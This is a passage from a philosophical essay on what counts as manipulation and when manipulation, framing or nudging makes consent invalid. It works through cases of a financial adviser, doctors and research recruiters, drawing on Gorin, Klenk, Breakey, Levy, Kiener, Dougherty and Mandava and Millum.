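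However, giving in to pressure can be sensible. In one of Barnhill's cases, one partner wants to go on a camping trip and the other doesn't. While they are discussing it, the first calls out to their children, "Who wants to go on a camping trip?" The children cheer, and the other partner agrees so as not to disappoint them. By then, going may be the best choice, so it is hard to say what mistake the other partner made. Barnhill's own definition does not cover this case either, and she classes it separately as manipulation of a situation.

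### Reasons and indifference to them

Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, argues against the common view among philosophers that manipulation must bypass or subvert a person's reason. In one example, a doctor has already decided not to give an expensive treatment to Ms Jackson, who is ninety and insists on having it. He tells her that 10% of patients do not survive it, when he could have said that 90% do, and she "refuses" it. The doctor uses an existing flaw in her reasoning, but he still leads her away from what she wants, every possible chance of better health. Gorin concludes from other cases that people can manipulate others using only good reasons. He later described manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, whether or not it subverts anyone's rationality.

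Massimo Renzo's 2025 account puts more weight on the effect. He argues that a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that they do either the wrong thing or the right thing for the wrong reason. This account explains Ms Jackson's case well but fits less easily with another of Gorin's examples, in which a doctor uses a framing effect to help a severely depressed patient make a decision that fits her considered judgment. Gorin calls this manipulation but doesn't consider it wrong. Renzo could say that the patient has decided for the wrong reason, but the doctor seems to be helping her respond to her reasons rather than interfering.

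The Stanford Encyclopedia raises the more general problem that there are several kinds of reasons. Given how Nora feels today, she has a reason to buy the bond. Given what she wants for her retirement, she may have a stronger reason not to. Until the theory specifies which reasons count, we can't use it to judge whether Paul is interfering with her response to them.

For Klenk, what marks manipulators is negligence rather than what they are trying to do. They choose a method without caring whether it reveals reasons to the other person. To tell whether Paul is manipulating Nora, we can ask whether he would have switched methods if this one had not helped her see her reasons. An honest persuader would have switched, but Paul would not, because he cares only whether the method works.

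This account is good at explaining people who manipulate without a plan. Someone who sulks to get their way may never think about the other person's reasoning. Paul may have said "guaranteed" to every client for twenty years because it sells bonds, without having heard of a cognitive bias.

But some speakers seem to count as manipulators on Klenk's account even though their listeners have no grounds for complaint. Suppose the law requires Paul to read out a clear explanation of how inflation affects the bond. He reads it only because he can't make the sale otherwise, and he would have read out gibberish just as willingly. Nora learns everything she needs to know. Paul is a manipulator by Klenk's test, but his indifference seems to be a fault in him rather than something he has done to Nora. Simkulet's objection that nudging is bullshit has a similar weakness, and Klenk himself compares manipulation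 to bullshit.

### Whether a strict definition is possible

In a 2025 book, Shlomo Cohen argues that no set of conditions picks out all manipulation and nothing else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he thinks that to see an influence as manipulation is to see it as operating a person like a mechanism. The comparison fits better as the influence gains features such as getting inside someone's head, exploiting their vulnerabilities, being hard to see through, having effects they don't want, and departing from what people expect in that situation, but no particular combination is required.

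This explains why Paul's conduct seems to get worse by degrees. Mentioning the guarantee once in a list of terms is innocent. Printing it in large type is more doubtful, and ringing Nora on the day of the crash to talk about nothing else is worse. But Cohen's account also counts as manipulation many influences that hardly anyone objects to, such as soothing a person's insecurities to keep a conversation smooth. Cohen concludes that manipulation isn't even typically bad, which is far from ordinary usage, since most people use the word as a criticism. The account also gives little help in deciding whether Nora's signature counts.

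This dispute continues. De Marco and Davies, in *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*, announced an exchange between Noggle and Cohen for September 2026, with comments from four other philosophers in March 2027. Barnhill has suggested elsewhere that applied ethicists can often do without an agreed definition. They can identify the feature of an influence that bothers people and ask whether it is objectionable. This seems the best approach to biases, because Paul's sales talk would be wrong under several of these theories, for different reasons, and the theories conflict mainly over less clear cases.

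### True statements chosen to mislead

Paul can mislead Nora without saying anything false. He might tell her that the guarantee is real, that her shares have lost a quarter of their value and that his other clients are sleeping better, but not mention inflation. If he knows that the bond is bad for her, this is deception by selection, because he is using true statements to make her believe that her savings will keep their value.

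It is harder to judge him if he sincerely thinks the bond is her best option. He might leave out inflation because he expects her to panic and make a worse choice. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, calls this "rational manipulation" and gives five conditions for it:

1. The speaker is trying to persuade the listener of a claim.
2. The speaker believes that the claim is true and justified.
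3. The speaker knows a true fact that the listener might count as important evidence against the claim.
4. The speaker leaves the fact out because it might lead the listener to the wrong conclusion.
5. The listener has no compelling reason to expect this.

Breakey argues that rational manipulation is usually wrong even when the claim is true. Nora has not agreed to let Paul filter the evidence, and she loses the chance to think the matter through and decide for herself. Her belief is also fragile, because she may lose confidence in both the bond and Paul when she reads about inflation. Breakey adds that rational manipulation fails a "sunlight test", since it would not work if the listener knew about it. Many nudges pass this test. Paul could explain why the word "guaranteed" is so attractive and still benefit from using it, but if he told Nora he was withholding a fact about the bond, she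 would almost certainly ask what it was.

Nobody can mention everything, and Breakey allows speakers to concentrate on the points they think matter most. Putting a fact in the small print so that the listener won't notice it still counts as suppressing it. But if Paul explains inflation properly and then dwells on the guarantee, he is not engaging in rational manipulation, although he may still be exploiting Nora's bias.

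Much depends on what the listener expects. Jurors know that the rules keep some evidence from them, and shoppers know that salespeople praise their own products. Breakey thinks the difficult cases involve people with mixed roles. A doctor may argue for a treatment as an expert but also have a duty to obtain informed consent, and someone whose best friend sells cars may expect the friend to be frank. Paul also has a mixed role, since he calls himself an adviser but earns his living from sales. If Nora reasonably thinks she is getting impartial advice, he can't excuse himself by saying that everyone knows how commissions work.

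### Sound arguments from insincere speakers

In Gorin's case "Trust Me", a person plans to tell an enormous lie in two months. To gain the victim's trust, the liar spends those months giving sensible advice and sound arguments, but then has to leave the country before telling the lie. Gorin thinks the victim was manipulated, even though the victim had good reasons to follow the advice. Klenk describes a politician who wins votes with good arguments for protecting the environment, although she doesn't care about the environment.

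Whether an argument is honest depends on what the speaker believes, not on what he wants. If Paul argues that shares will fall for another ten years but thinks this is nonsense, he is being dishonest even if the argument is valid, because he is giving Nora a reason he thinks is bad. If he believes every step and makes the argument only for the commission, the argument itself is honest. People can offer good reasons from selfish motives, and Nora can assess Paul's reasons without knowing his motives, though she would be wise to ask how he is paid. The dishonesty in "Trust Me" is in the plan to betray the victim's trust, which does not make the earlier advice bad.

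The political theorist Keith Dowding has proposed a stricter rule for democratic debate: speakers should not appeal to reasons they don't accept themselves. This rule seems too strict for Nora's case. If her religion forbade her to invest in alcohol companies, Paul could honestly tell her that a fund held none, whether or not he shared her faith. He would be dishonest if he pretended to share it, like the sceptical candidate in another of Gorin's cases who quotes Scripture to attract religious voters.

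### Apt emotions and true beliefs

Honest argument can appeal to emotion. Noggle describes someone who talks about starving children in vivid detail so that the listener will be sad enough to give their suffering the weight it deserves. He calls this "non-rational counselling" and denies that it is manipulation. Similarly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, graphic warnings against smoking may be unobjectionable even when they tell smokers nothing new.

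Paul might tell Nora about a retired client who kept everything in guaranteed bonds and can no longer afford to heat her house. The story may help Nora take inflation as seriously as she should if many people in her position end up like this client. But if only one client in a thousand does, it exploits her tendency to judge a risk by how easily she can picture it. Some cases will be borderline because people disagree about how much fear a risk deserves, but Paul knows whether he picked the story because it is typical or because of how bad the outcome was.

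A speaker can also use a bias to lead someone to a true belief. Suppose the bond really is wrong for Nora, and a different adviser, Mira, puts her off by calling it "a certain loss". The loss isn't certain, because prices might hardly rise, but Mira knows that Nora responds to certainty. In a similar case discussed by Klenk, Kelly wants Bart to vote for Joe Biden. Bart trusts only sources that favour Donald Trump, so Kelly appeals to his belief that people associated with donkeys belong in office. Klenk assumes that voting for Biden is the reasonable choice and is unsure whether Kelly manipulates Bart.

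On most of the accounts, Mira manipulates Nora. Renzo would say that Nora has done the right thing for the wrong reason. On his 1996 account, Noggle would say that Mira has tried to give Nora a belief that falls short of Mira's own standards. Barnhill accepts that manipulation can benefit its target, as when a nurse flirts with a stubborn patient to get him to take his heart medicine. Nora has also gained less than it seems, because she can't defend her true belief and the next person who says "guaranteed" may change her mind again.

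The case would be different if Nora had decided calmly, before the crash, to keep her shares through any fall, and had asked Mira to hold her to it. Mira would then be using the bias to carry out Nora's own decision. This is close to Gorin's example of the depressed patient, and it helps explain why that doctor seems to have done nothing wrong.

### Whether nudges are reasons

Defenders of nudging often argue that people have to describe a choice in some way, so a deliberate frame is no worse than an accidental one. The Stanford Encyclopedia answers that a man on a crowded underground train can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to shove a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

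Neil Levy defends nudges in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019). He argues that well-designed nudges do not bypass reasoning, because they present reasons to mental mechanisms that exist to respond to such reasons. When someone makes one option prominent, people tend to take this as a recommendation, and following recommendations is often rational. McKenzie and his colleagues found some support for this. When they made one option the default, participants were more likely to say that they had chosen an option because it was what the experimenters wanted.

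Levy also reinterprets a study of lung specialists. When researchers described a patient and asked whether to order a scan, 54% ordered one. When the specialists read that another doctor had already ordered the scan, 71% let it go ahead. The researchers attributed the difference to bias. Levy replies that another doctor's decision is evidence about what the patient needs, and that it is sensible to take it into account.

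Levy's argument does not excuse Paul. If Nora takes his emphasis on "guaranteed" as a sign that he thinks the bond suits her, and he doesn't think so, he has given her false evidence. Levy accepts that bad frames and defaults can undermine autonomy by supplying bad reasons, much as lies do. In *Nudges to reason* (2017), he had already told a critic that some uses of such nudges may threaten autonomy, but denied that this worry was specific to nudges.

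In *If Nudges Treat Their Targets as Rational Agents, Nonconsensual Neurointerventions Can Too*, Douglas gives the strongest reply to the view that people respond to nudges as recommendations. To recognise a recommendation, a person must be somewhat sensitive to whether anyone has made one. Someone who takes every receipt on the pavement as advice to visit the shop is not recognising recommendations, even if somebody occasionally drops one for that purpose. If people responded to nudges as recommendations, nudges should work better when people know they are meant as advice. Most studies have found no such improvement. In one, placing healthy food prominently was just as effective whether or not the researchers disclosed their motives.

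Levy could answer that a nudge gives a reason if people respond to it more when they actually have that reason. Douglas tests this idea by imagining a prison canteen where the staff spray a thirst-inducing hormone into the air because the prisoners drink too little. If the hormone works best on the most dehydrated prisoners, those with the most reason to drink respond the most. The spray would then count as giving reasons, although it hardly seems to treat the prisoners as rational.

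The disclosure studies don't settle the matter, because Michaelsen found that many participants in such studies hadn't understood what the researchers told them. Still, Levy needs evidence that people distinguish real recommendations from accidental ones. Even with that evidence, the argument would apply only where people take a nudge as advice. Nora would probably still feel some relief at the word "guaranteed" if she knew that Paul wasn't recommending anything.

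### Methods that work equally well for true and false conclusions

The emphasis on "guaranteed" would persuade Nora about equally well whether or not the bond suited her. This may be what makes it dishonest, because honest arguments should work better for true conclusions than for false ones.

Suppose that the bond suits a proportion *p* of Paul's frightened clients, and that his method persuades a proportion *t* of the clients it suits and *f* of the others. Then the share of buyers whom the bond suits is *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*). If the bond suits half of the clients and the word "guaranteed" persuades 60% of both groups, the bond will suit half of the buyers, as if Paul had picked them at random. If a full comparison of the options instead persuades 60% of the clients the bond suits and 20% of the others, the bond will suit three-quarters of the buyers. When *t* and *f* are equal,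 a client's agreement is no evidence of whether the bond suits that client.

The test gives a mixture of good and bad verdicts:

| What the adviser does | Does it work better for true conclusions? | Is it honest? |
|---|---|---|
| Compares what Nora's money would buy under each option | Yes | Yes |
| Tells only the favourable truths about the bond | Not much | No, if she expects the whole story |
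| Gives a sound argument only for the commission | Yes | Yes, though the motive is selfish |
| Tells a vivid story | Only if the story is typical | Yes, if the story is typical |
| Calls the bond "a certain loss" when it is a bad buy | No | No, although the conclusion is true |
| Says "I'd buy it", and means it | No, if she can't check | Yes |

A sincere recommendation is the clearest counterexample to the test. Nora may trust Paul completely and know nothing about bonds, so "I'd buy it" would persuade her just as well if he were wrong. But he has told her what he thinks, and people could hardly manage without taking each other's word for things. "Trust Me" gives a counterexample in the other direction, because sound arguments pass the test even when they are part of a dishonest plan.

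If the test considered when people use a method as well as how it works, honest recommendations would pass, but so would some that exploit a bias. A competent, honest adviser mostly says "I'd buy it" about good investments, so over many meetings the recommendation does favour the truth. Levy suggests something similar in *Nudges in a post-truth world*, where a mental process counts as part of reasoning if it regularly and reliably supports better deliberation. But an adviser who exploited the word "guaranteed" only with clients whom the bond suited would have an excellent record too.

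So a method is not dishonest just because it works equally well for true and false conclusions. Dishonesty also depends on what the speaker believes and what he lets the listener think he is doing. But we can use the test to tell whether the listener could catch the speaker's mistakes. If Mira has made an error, Nora has a chance of spotting it when Mira compares the options openly, but Nora's reaction to the phrase "a certain loss" won't reveal it to either of them. Breakey similarly argues that suppressing evidence protects the speaker's own belief from criticism. People tend to overrate their own judgment, so this matters even when the speaker means well.

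Paul can apply the test to himself before he meets Nora by asking whether she would still sign if the bond were a bad choice for her. If she would, and he lets her think she is weighing reasons, he is not arguing honestly, even if the bond happens to suit her.

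## When manipulation makes consent invalid

Even if Paul manipulated Nora into buying the bond, the sale may still be valid. We can criticise how he behaved without claiming that her consent was invalid, which would mean he had no right to take her money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many medical ethicists think manipulation undermines consent. They agree much less about which influences are manipulative. Even if they settled that, they would still need to explain when manipulation makes consent invalid, because consent can be valid even when the person who obtained it did so wrongly.

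### Wrongs that leave consent intact

The simplest way to connect the two judgments is the philosopher David Owens's view that consent is invalid when the person who obtained it wronged the giver in doing so.

*Why does duress undermine consent?* (Dougherty 2019) describes a customer who tells the owner of a struggling nightclub that unless she lets him into the VIP area, he will stop coming, which would cost the club $1,000. Her consent is valid. If he instead threatens to spread false rumours that would cost the club the same amount, her consent is invalid. She is under equal financial pressure both times, so pressure can't explain why only the first consent is valid. The explanation is that he is entitled to take his custom elsewhere but not to slander her.

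But Dougherty then varies the first case. The customer had promised never to make threats of this kind, or he is the owner's husband and the threat humiliates her. Either way he wrongs her, yet she has still validly let him in. Owens's condition therefore seems too broad. On Dougherty's own principle, consent given under threat is normally invalid if three things are true:

1. The person consents only because someone has attached a penalty to refusing.
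2. The person has a legitimate complaint about this.
3. The complaint is about how the penalty changes their incentives to refuse.

The humiliated owner's complaint fails the last condition, because it concerns the insult and not the price of saying no.

Dougherty offers this as an account of penalties, and choosing a persuasive word doesn't impose a penalty. Still, the third condition suggests a more general rule that a wrong invalidates consent only if it lies in how the decision was influenced. If Paul is rude to Nora while explaining the bond properly, he wrongs her, but her consent to buy it is still valid. If repeating "guaranteed" wrongs her at all, it does so by influencing her decision. The harder question is which influences on a decision people can legitimately complain about.

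### Deception about dealbreakers

Lies are the clearest example. Dougherty argued in 2013 that deceiving someone into sex is seriously wrong, however trivial the lie seems, if it hides a dealbreaker. Suppose Owen would sleep only with a fan of his favourite band, and Riya pretends to be one. Dougherty reasoned that people waive only the rights they intend to waive, and Owen never intended to permit sex with someone indifferent to the band.

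Bromwich and Millum (2018), in *Lies, Control, and Consent*, accept the verdict but reject Dougherty's explanation of it. They discuss a case that Dougherty also considered, in which Courtney agrees to store Candace's antique skis. Neither knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin, and Courtney would have refused if she had known. Dougherty's explanation implies that Courtney's consent is invalid, even though nobody lied. Dougherty accepts this and says that Candace's justifiable ignorance excuses her.

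That reply is less convincing when ignorance is easier to foresee. Two near-strangers about to sleep together can be fairly sure that at least one of them has some trait the other would reject. Bromwich and Millum argue that if an undiscovered dealbreaker voids consent, the couple ought to spend about an hour going through possible dealbreakers first. They add that the explanation blurs the line between sex without consent and sex that someone regrets. A romantic who hoped for a spiritual connection, and would have refused if he had known how empty he would feel, would count as never having consented.

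Bromwich and Millum argue that a lie undermines consent when it gives the liar control over the other person's decision. In their example, Yadira asks Dashawn for $50 for child refugees, intending to keep it. She knows he would refuse if he knew the truth, so by hiding it she makes his decision for him, much as she would with a serious threat. Candace had no such power over Courtney, because she knew no more about the skis than Courtney did. On this account, the fact that someone would have refused matters when another person has deceived them to prevent it. In Hanna's argument about framing, it matters even when nobody has interfered.

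Like Yadira, a surgeon who quotes the survival figure to get a signature uses what he knows may decide the matter, but unlike her, he may have concealed nothing. Bromwich and Millum count some omissions as deception, such as when a doctor lists a drug's side effects but leaves out a serious one, implying that the list is complete. A surgeon who lets a poor survival rate pass for a good one also deceives, and so does Paul if he doesn't mention inflation. But if Paul explains inflation and still repeats "guaranteed", any defect in Nora's consent must have another source.

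### Manipulation without deception

Mandava and Millum (2013), in *Manipulation in the Enrollment of Research Participants*, think that in such cases there is no defect. They divide manipulation into three kinds, all of which they consider disrespectful of autonomy, and hold that only deception about the decision itself makes consent invalid:

| Kind | How it works | Example | Is the consent valid? |
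|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | Misleads someone about facts relevant to the decision | Bill sells Anne a broken bicycle after telling her it is in perfect shape | No |
| Motivational | Gets someone to act on a desire they would reject on reflection | A Hare Krishna member gives a passer-by a flower, then asks for a donation | Yes |
| Circumstantial | Wrongfully changes someone's situation so that agreeing becomes the most reasonable choice | Peter invites John to an expensive dinner and leaves his own wallet at home on purpose | Yes |

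The passer-by knows what she is giving and to whom, and she can walk away. John can pay his half and leave. Mandava and Millum hold that a threat invalidates consent roughly when it leaves the person no reasonable alternative to complying, and neither the flower nor the missing wallet does that.

Mandava and Millum's main case is Dr Khan, who is struggling to recruit patients for a trial of a blood pressure drug. A colleague tells him to make patients wait outside his office, then put on his white coat and stethoscope and ask them from behind his desk, because patients don't like to say no to doctors. Mandava and Millum judge that this would be motivational manipulation and would be wrong, but that patients who agreed would have given valid consent. They say the same of an imagined study in the Gambia, where researchers know that mothers tend to follow one another's example and so choose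 enthusiastic women to speak first at an information session.

Even when consent is valid, researchers may use these tactics only if the study is valuable enough and no less objectionable method would work. In one district of northern Ghana, research apparently cannot go ahead without the local chief's approval, and some people may then enrol because they feel they must respect his wishes. Mandava and Millum think a sufficiently important study could justify recruiting them anyway.

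Researchers who rely on people's mental shortcuts aren't always manipulating them. In one district, residents trust the local research centre because its work has improved their health. If a researcher's study is like the centre's other work, stressing his link with the centre helps residents decide sensibly. If he only wants publications for his own career, he is exploiting their trust.

The weak point in this account is the standard of a reasonable alternative, which Mandava and Millum borrow from the question of when threats excuse wrongdoing. Dougherty accepts a high bar for excuses but sees no reason for one in consent. There is good reason to treat the two differently. If Sinead breaks Chuck's arm because of a mild threat, excusing her makes Chuck bear the consequences of her weakness. But when the person making the threat is also the one seeking consent, denying him permission burdens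 nobody else. So even if Dr Khan's patients could reasonably refuse, that does not prove that their consent is valid. But because wearing a white coat is not a threat, they would still need some legitimate complaint about his tactics for their consent to be invalid.

### Betty and Alan

In 2021 the philosopher Maximilian Kiener examined whether three conditions that writers on nudging commonly use, mostly for public policy, can also be used to judge when medical consent is voluntary. First, a nudge should be easy to resist without unusual willpower or psychological expertise. Second, it should be transparent. Third, it should respect rationality, neither disrupting good reasoning nor exploiting bad reasoning.

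In Kiener's example, Betty has early cervical cancer that surgery would almost certainly cure. She refuses surgery because she feels well and believes that people with cancer look ill, and because racial prejudice stops her from trusting her doctor, who is Black. These details come from a real case, but Kiener invents another, that Betty thinks white men from her religious community are almost infallible. Her doctor asks a white male nurse from that community to tell her to take the evidence very seriously and then make up her own mind.

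This influence fails all three conditions. Betty does not know why the doctor chose this nurse, she would believe almost anything he told her, and she trusts him for a bad reason. Kiener concedes that her consent may be invalid if she agrees to surgery only because she thinks he wants her to. In the version that interests Kiener, she looks at the evidence, realises how stubborn she has been and agrees because surgery will cure her. Kiener considers this consent valid because the nurse's influence ended before she decided about the operation.

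One could object that the nurse nudged Betty only into looking at evidence, so her case doesn't test nudging people into consent. Kiener answers that directing attention can also make consent invalid, as when a doctor emphasizes some facts and makes others less noticeable. It therefore matters that the evidence the nurse pointed to was fair and complete. If he had directed Betty to the survival rate alone, she would have reasoned for herself, but from evidence someone else had selected to produce a particular answer.

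Alan tells the public that everyone has a duty to volunteer for medical research, but he dreads medical procedures and has never volunteered. Carl, a researcher with a grudge against him, secretly arranges to join him on a live television programme and asks him to take part in a trial. Alan sees exactly what Carl is doing. He is experienced at interviews and could easily dodge the question, but he is tired and says yes.

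Kiener thinks Carl's influence meets all three conditions and still invalidates Alan's consent. Carl laid a trap, cut short Alan's thinking and broke a researcher's duty not to sabotage a volunteer's decision. Owens's view supports this verdict, as does the view of the seventeenth-century jurist Samuel Pufendorf that people can disqualify themselves from receiving consent by breaking the rules of their role.

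The verdict on Alan is less certain than the one on Betty. Mandava and Millum imagine Sebastian, who gives to charity only when his colleagues are watching. Asking him for money when he happens to be in the break room is fair, but luring him there with a false promise of free cake wrongs him. They class the lure as circumstantial manipulation, so on their account his donation would still be valid. Alan's agreement looks much the same. Kiener allows that consent obtained by Carl's methods might be valid outside medicine but sets a higher standard for researchers.

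The disagreement matters less in practice, because Carl may not treat Alan's answer on television as final. He would still have to explain the trial and ask Alan to confirm his decision. If Alan says yes again after a night's sleep, with no audience and no embarrassment about backing out, the ambush no longer explains his consent.

Kiener still gives ease of resistance a smaller role, as an imperfect sign of whether someone has taken illegitimate control. It is imperfect because someone with a mortgage to pay may find it harder to refuse a million pounds for their sofa than to defy a threat of a beating, yet only the threat would invalidate their consent to the sale.

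### Whether the doctor could justify the influence to the patient

Kiener concludes that a nudge invalidates medical consent if and only if the person who used it could not justify it to the person consenting. The patient need not ask for a justification, but there must be a good reason why the doctor was allowed to get her consent in this way. That reason must respect her own claims on the doctor, so good results for other people are not enough. Twisting a man's arm to save thousands of lives, for example, may be right overall and still wrong him.

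Kiener derives three duties for doctors from this idea. They must honour their patients' trust, which rules out abusing their power and doing anything that patients would justifiably resent if they found out. Doctors must also let patients pursue their own idea of a good life, and assist decisions without illegitimately controlling them.

In another of Kiener's examples, a woman refuses a vaccine because of conspiracy theories, and her physician asks whether she has considered that anti-vaccine propaganda might be a foreign plot to weaken Americans' health. If the question makes her see that her way of thinking would support any number of theories that contradict each other, and she drops them all, the physician has helped her decide. If she instead adopts the new theory and the physician encourages her, her consent is invalid, even though the vaccine is good for her.

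Betty's case also passes, though perhaps only narrowly. She might be furious to learn why that nurse came to see her, but it is hard to see what right she had to decide with her prejudice left undisturbed. Her Black doctor has a stronger complaint, because the doctor had to send someone else to be believed. That complaint matters to whether the plan was right overall, but it doesn't show that the plan wronged Betty.

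The "if" half of Kiener's criterion has the same problem as Owens's view. Suppose a surgeon promises not to mention surgery at a patient's next appointment, breaks the promise, and then explains the operation fairly. The patient may justifiably resent the broken promise, but if she considers the operation for a week and agrees to it, her consent seems valid. The criterion needs something like Dougherty's third condition, so that it covers only failures to justify how the doctor influenced the decision.

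Even with that repair, Kiener still disagrees with Mandava and Millum about Dr Khan. Dr Khan can hardly tell his patients that he kept them waiting to make it harder for them to refuse, and he is using his superior position against them, so their consent is invalid by Kiener's standard. This seems the better verdict for patients who would otherwise have declined, since the trial is for his benefit and they trusted him as their doctor. That verdict would not apply to every patient who is a little in awe of a doctor's white coat, because doctors have ordinary reasons to wear one.

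How the criterion applies to the surgeon who quotes the survival figure depends on his reason for quoting it. He might have a good answer if the patient had told him that she wanted the best chance of being alive in five years and that talk of death made her panic. "I wanted you to sign" is not a good answer. Many surgeons fall between these cases: they think the operation is best but have never asked what the patient cares about. To judge them, we need to know whether patients have a claim against this sort of influence.

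### Whether people have a right against manipulation

According to *Manipulation in Work and Play* (Parmer 2024), Sophie Gibert rejects the common view that manipulation is wrong because it interferes with reasoning. She holds that it is wrong only when it infringes some other right against interference. One of her counterexamples is a saleswoman who shows a customer the suits first so that the sweaters and ties seem cheap by comparison. Another is a basketball player who taunts an opponent for playing safe so that he takes bad risks. Both make someone reason worse, but Gibert thinks neither wrongs anybody.

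If manipulation invalidates consent only when it infringes a right, that would explain why exploiting the same bias can be acceptable in a shop but not in a hospital. Patients might have a right to a doctor's help with their decisions, which shoppers don't have against a saleswoman. It would also mean that we can't tell whether a manipulative influence invalidates consent until we identify the right it infringes.

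Parmer replies that people argue about the ethics of sales tricks and trash talk too, so Gibert cannot assume they are innocent. Even if they are, that may be because the conventions of competition suspend a presumption against manipulation that holds elsewhere. Parmer also accuses Gibert of inventing rights as she needs them. In one case, Molly wants to date Tom, who is not tall, and tells him truthfully that her friend Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested. Gibert says Molly infringes Tom's right not to be misled, but offers no general theory of which such rights people have.

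The dispute makes little difference in medical consultations, where no competitive convention applies. Parmer would presume that manipulating a patient is wrong, and Gibert could reach the same conclusion from the patient's right to decide what happens to her body. They disagree about salespeople, because Parmer thinks their tricks need a convention to excuse them and Gibert does not.

Another way to protect patients is to keep nudging and consent apart. In *Doctors, Patients, and Nudging in the Clinical Context*, Ploug and Holm reject three existing positions on how the two fit together, arguing that none adequately protects autonomy. They suggest that nudging and informed consent are valuable in different domains of interaction. This is easy to accept when a hospital puts fruit at eye level in its canteen, because doing so doesn't require patients' consent. It is harder to apply when a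 surgeon needs consent to operate, because the surgeon has to describe the risk somehow and the description may work as a nudge.

### Whether framing is unavoidable

Director builds a defence of framing on this fact in *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent*. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A doctor must describe a treatment in some way, and any description may sway the patient.
2. If swaying her like this is manipulation, the doctor manipulates her whichever description he uses.
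3. A wrong that is equally present in every option is no reason to choose one option over another.
4. One description leads her towards the treatment that best achieves what she wants, and the other leads her away from it.
5. So the doctor should use the first description.

Other defenders of nudging have said that unavoidable influence isn't manipulation. Director claims, more carefully, that the influence may be manipulative and even wrong, but that its wrongness doesn't affect the comparison.

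Noggle's case of the rival shoved off a crowded train seems to count against any argument of this kind. Director replies that a man who can't avoid bumping into somebody should do it harmlessly or helpfully, so the case proves only that we should not nudge people into harm.

That reply doesn't go far enough. Suppose the man shoves a stranger out at a station where he correctly believes she would be better off. She can still object to the shove, even though it helped her and some accidental bumping was inevitable, because he could have avoided deciding where she got off.

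Doctors are often in the same position. A doctor has to choose some wording, but can give both figures, ask the patient what they mean to her and let her think overnight. Director's worry about which figure comes first shows at most that some influence remains. It doesn't show that every way of talking to her is equally manipulative, which the second step requires. The argument works best when the options are equally manipulative, for instance in an emergency with time for one sentence. Then a doctor who knows what the patient wants may as well use the description that helps, rather than choosing between the two at random.

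A doctor may also do no wrong in treating a patient who has not validly consented. Dougherty describes a patient who needs urgent treatment but is too drunk to give valid consent. The urgency permits the physician to treat this patient, guided by whatever is known of the patient's wishes, but it does not make the consent valid. Unavoidable framing could likewise be permissible without the consent being valid. Gelfand thinks it obvious that an unavoidable nudge does not invalidate consent, presumably because nobody could otherwise consent to anything. That is a good reason to accept consent given under ordinary framing, unless one is prepared to follow Hanna in doubting consent itself. It does not apply to Carl's ambush or Dr Khan's waiting room, which were easy to avoid.

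Director tries to close this gap with two accounts of autonomy. On the first, a choice is autonomous if it fits the person's own desires, so framing that leads a patient to what she wants makes her more autonomous. On the second, autonomy depends on how the choice came about. Director thinks that only something as drastic as coercion or a cult's indoctrination undermines autonomy on this second account, and that a few well-chosen words do not. If a malicious doctor uses framing to get a patient to agree to an operation she has no reason to want, her consent is invalid on the first account but valid on the second. The second result is hard to believe, which suggests that manipulation in conversation can undermine autonomy even when it is much milder than indoctrination.

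### Manipulation for the person's own good

The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that few if any philosophers think manipulation is wrong only because it harms people, since people keep arguing about nudges even after agreeing that they help. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two other objections: manipulation insults people's dignity by depriving them of agency, and it replaces a person's choice about their own life with that of an outsider who probably knows less about that life. The second objection is weaker when a surgeon knows far more than the patient about operations, but the patient usually knows more about what she would give up for another five years of life.

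Owens can explain how an act that benefits someone might still wrong them. In his treatment of harmless trespass, which Healey discusses, Owens appeals to what he calls a permissive interest. This is roughly people's interest in deciding what others may do to them or their property, apart from any damage. A walker who crosses a garden and leaves no trace may wrong its owner because the owner had the right to say no. Similarly, a patient who recovers well after a surgeon tricked her into an operation could still complain that the decision was hers.

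By contrast, Gorin and several colleagues hold that when a doctor can't correct a patient's bias by talking to her, the patient's best interests, judged by professional and ethical standards, can justify a nudge. Kiener objects that this approach would probably justify vaccinating the woman who has swapped one conspiracy theory for another. It also leaves out nudges that improve the decision itself, such as speaking slowly and calmly to an overwhelmed patient or encouraging her to decide later.

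Director is closer to Kiener than this suggests, because Director argues that the doctor should aim at whatever best achieves what the patient wants. That makes the defence more attractive but also more demanding, since the doctor has to find out what the patient wants before choosing the words. The defence is most convincing when the patient has already decided. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia, Tonya has freely resolved to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into keeping her resolution. Irving supports a choice that Tonya made for herself, though it would have been better to do so without manipulation. A surgeon who uses framing to steer an undecided patient towards surgery has no such choice to support, and a good outcome can't replace the patient's consent.

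### When someone else did the manipulating

Kiener's criterion concerns the conduct of the person who receives consent, so it doesn't cover a patient whom someone else has manipulated. Suppose Ruth's son wants her to have an operation and falsely tells her that her surgeon has privately said she would die within a year without it. The surgeon explains everything accurately, and Ruth repeats it back correctly. She doesn't mention her son's story because she assumes the surgeon is sparing her feelings, and she signs the consent form.

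The surgeon has done nothing wrong, but that doesn't make Ruth's consent valid, any more than it did for the patient with undetected Alzheimer's disease. Bromwich and Millum write that other people's actions can undermine voluntariness, "most notably", but not only, the actions of the person who receives consent. Ruth's son has controlled her decision just as Yadira controlled Dashawn's. The surgeon gave Ruth every chance to refuse, which might seem enough to someone who thinks consent exists to give people a fair chance to do so, but this is a better argument for excusing him than for saying that she agreed. If he learns of the lie before operating, he must talk to her again, which would be puzzling if he already had her permission.

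Consent given under pressure from a third party can still be valid. In one of Dougherty's cases, a bully will smash a woman's vase unless a bystander smashes her teapot. She asks the bystander, who can't stop the bully, to smash the teapot. Her consent is valid because, given the threat he can't remove, she really wants him to do it. In another case, the bully will smash her glasses unless she asks a stranger to pinch her. The request alone saves the glasses, so she doesn't want to be pinched, and a stranger who knows this would wrong her by pinching her.

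The same question is useful when the pressure comes from family. If Ruth's son told her truthfully that he was terrified of losing her, and she chose surgery for his sake, she would want the surgeon to operate. If he had threatened never to visit again unless she signed the form, she might hope the surgeon would find a reason not to operate. A surgeon can sometimes find out which is true by talking to her alone. But Dougherty assumes that the person under pressure has accurate beliefs, so the question doesn't show that Ruth's consent is valid when she sincerely wants the operation only because of her son's lie.

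### Consent that is valid to a degree

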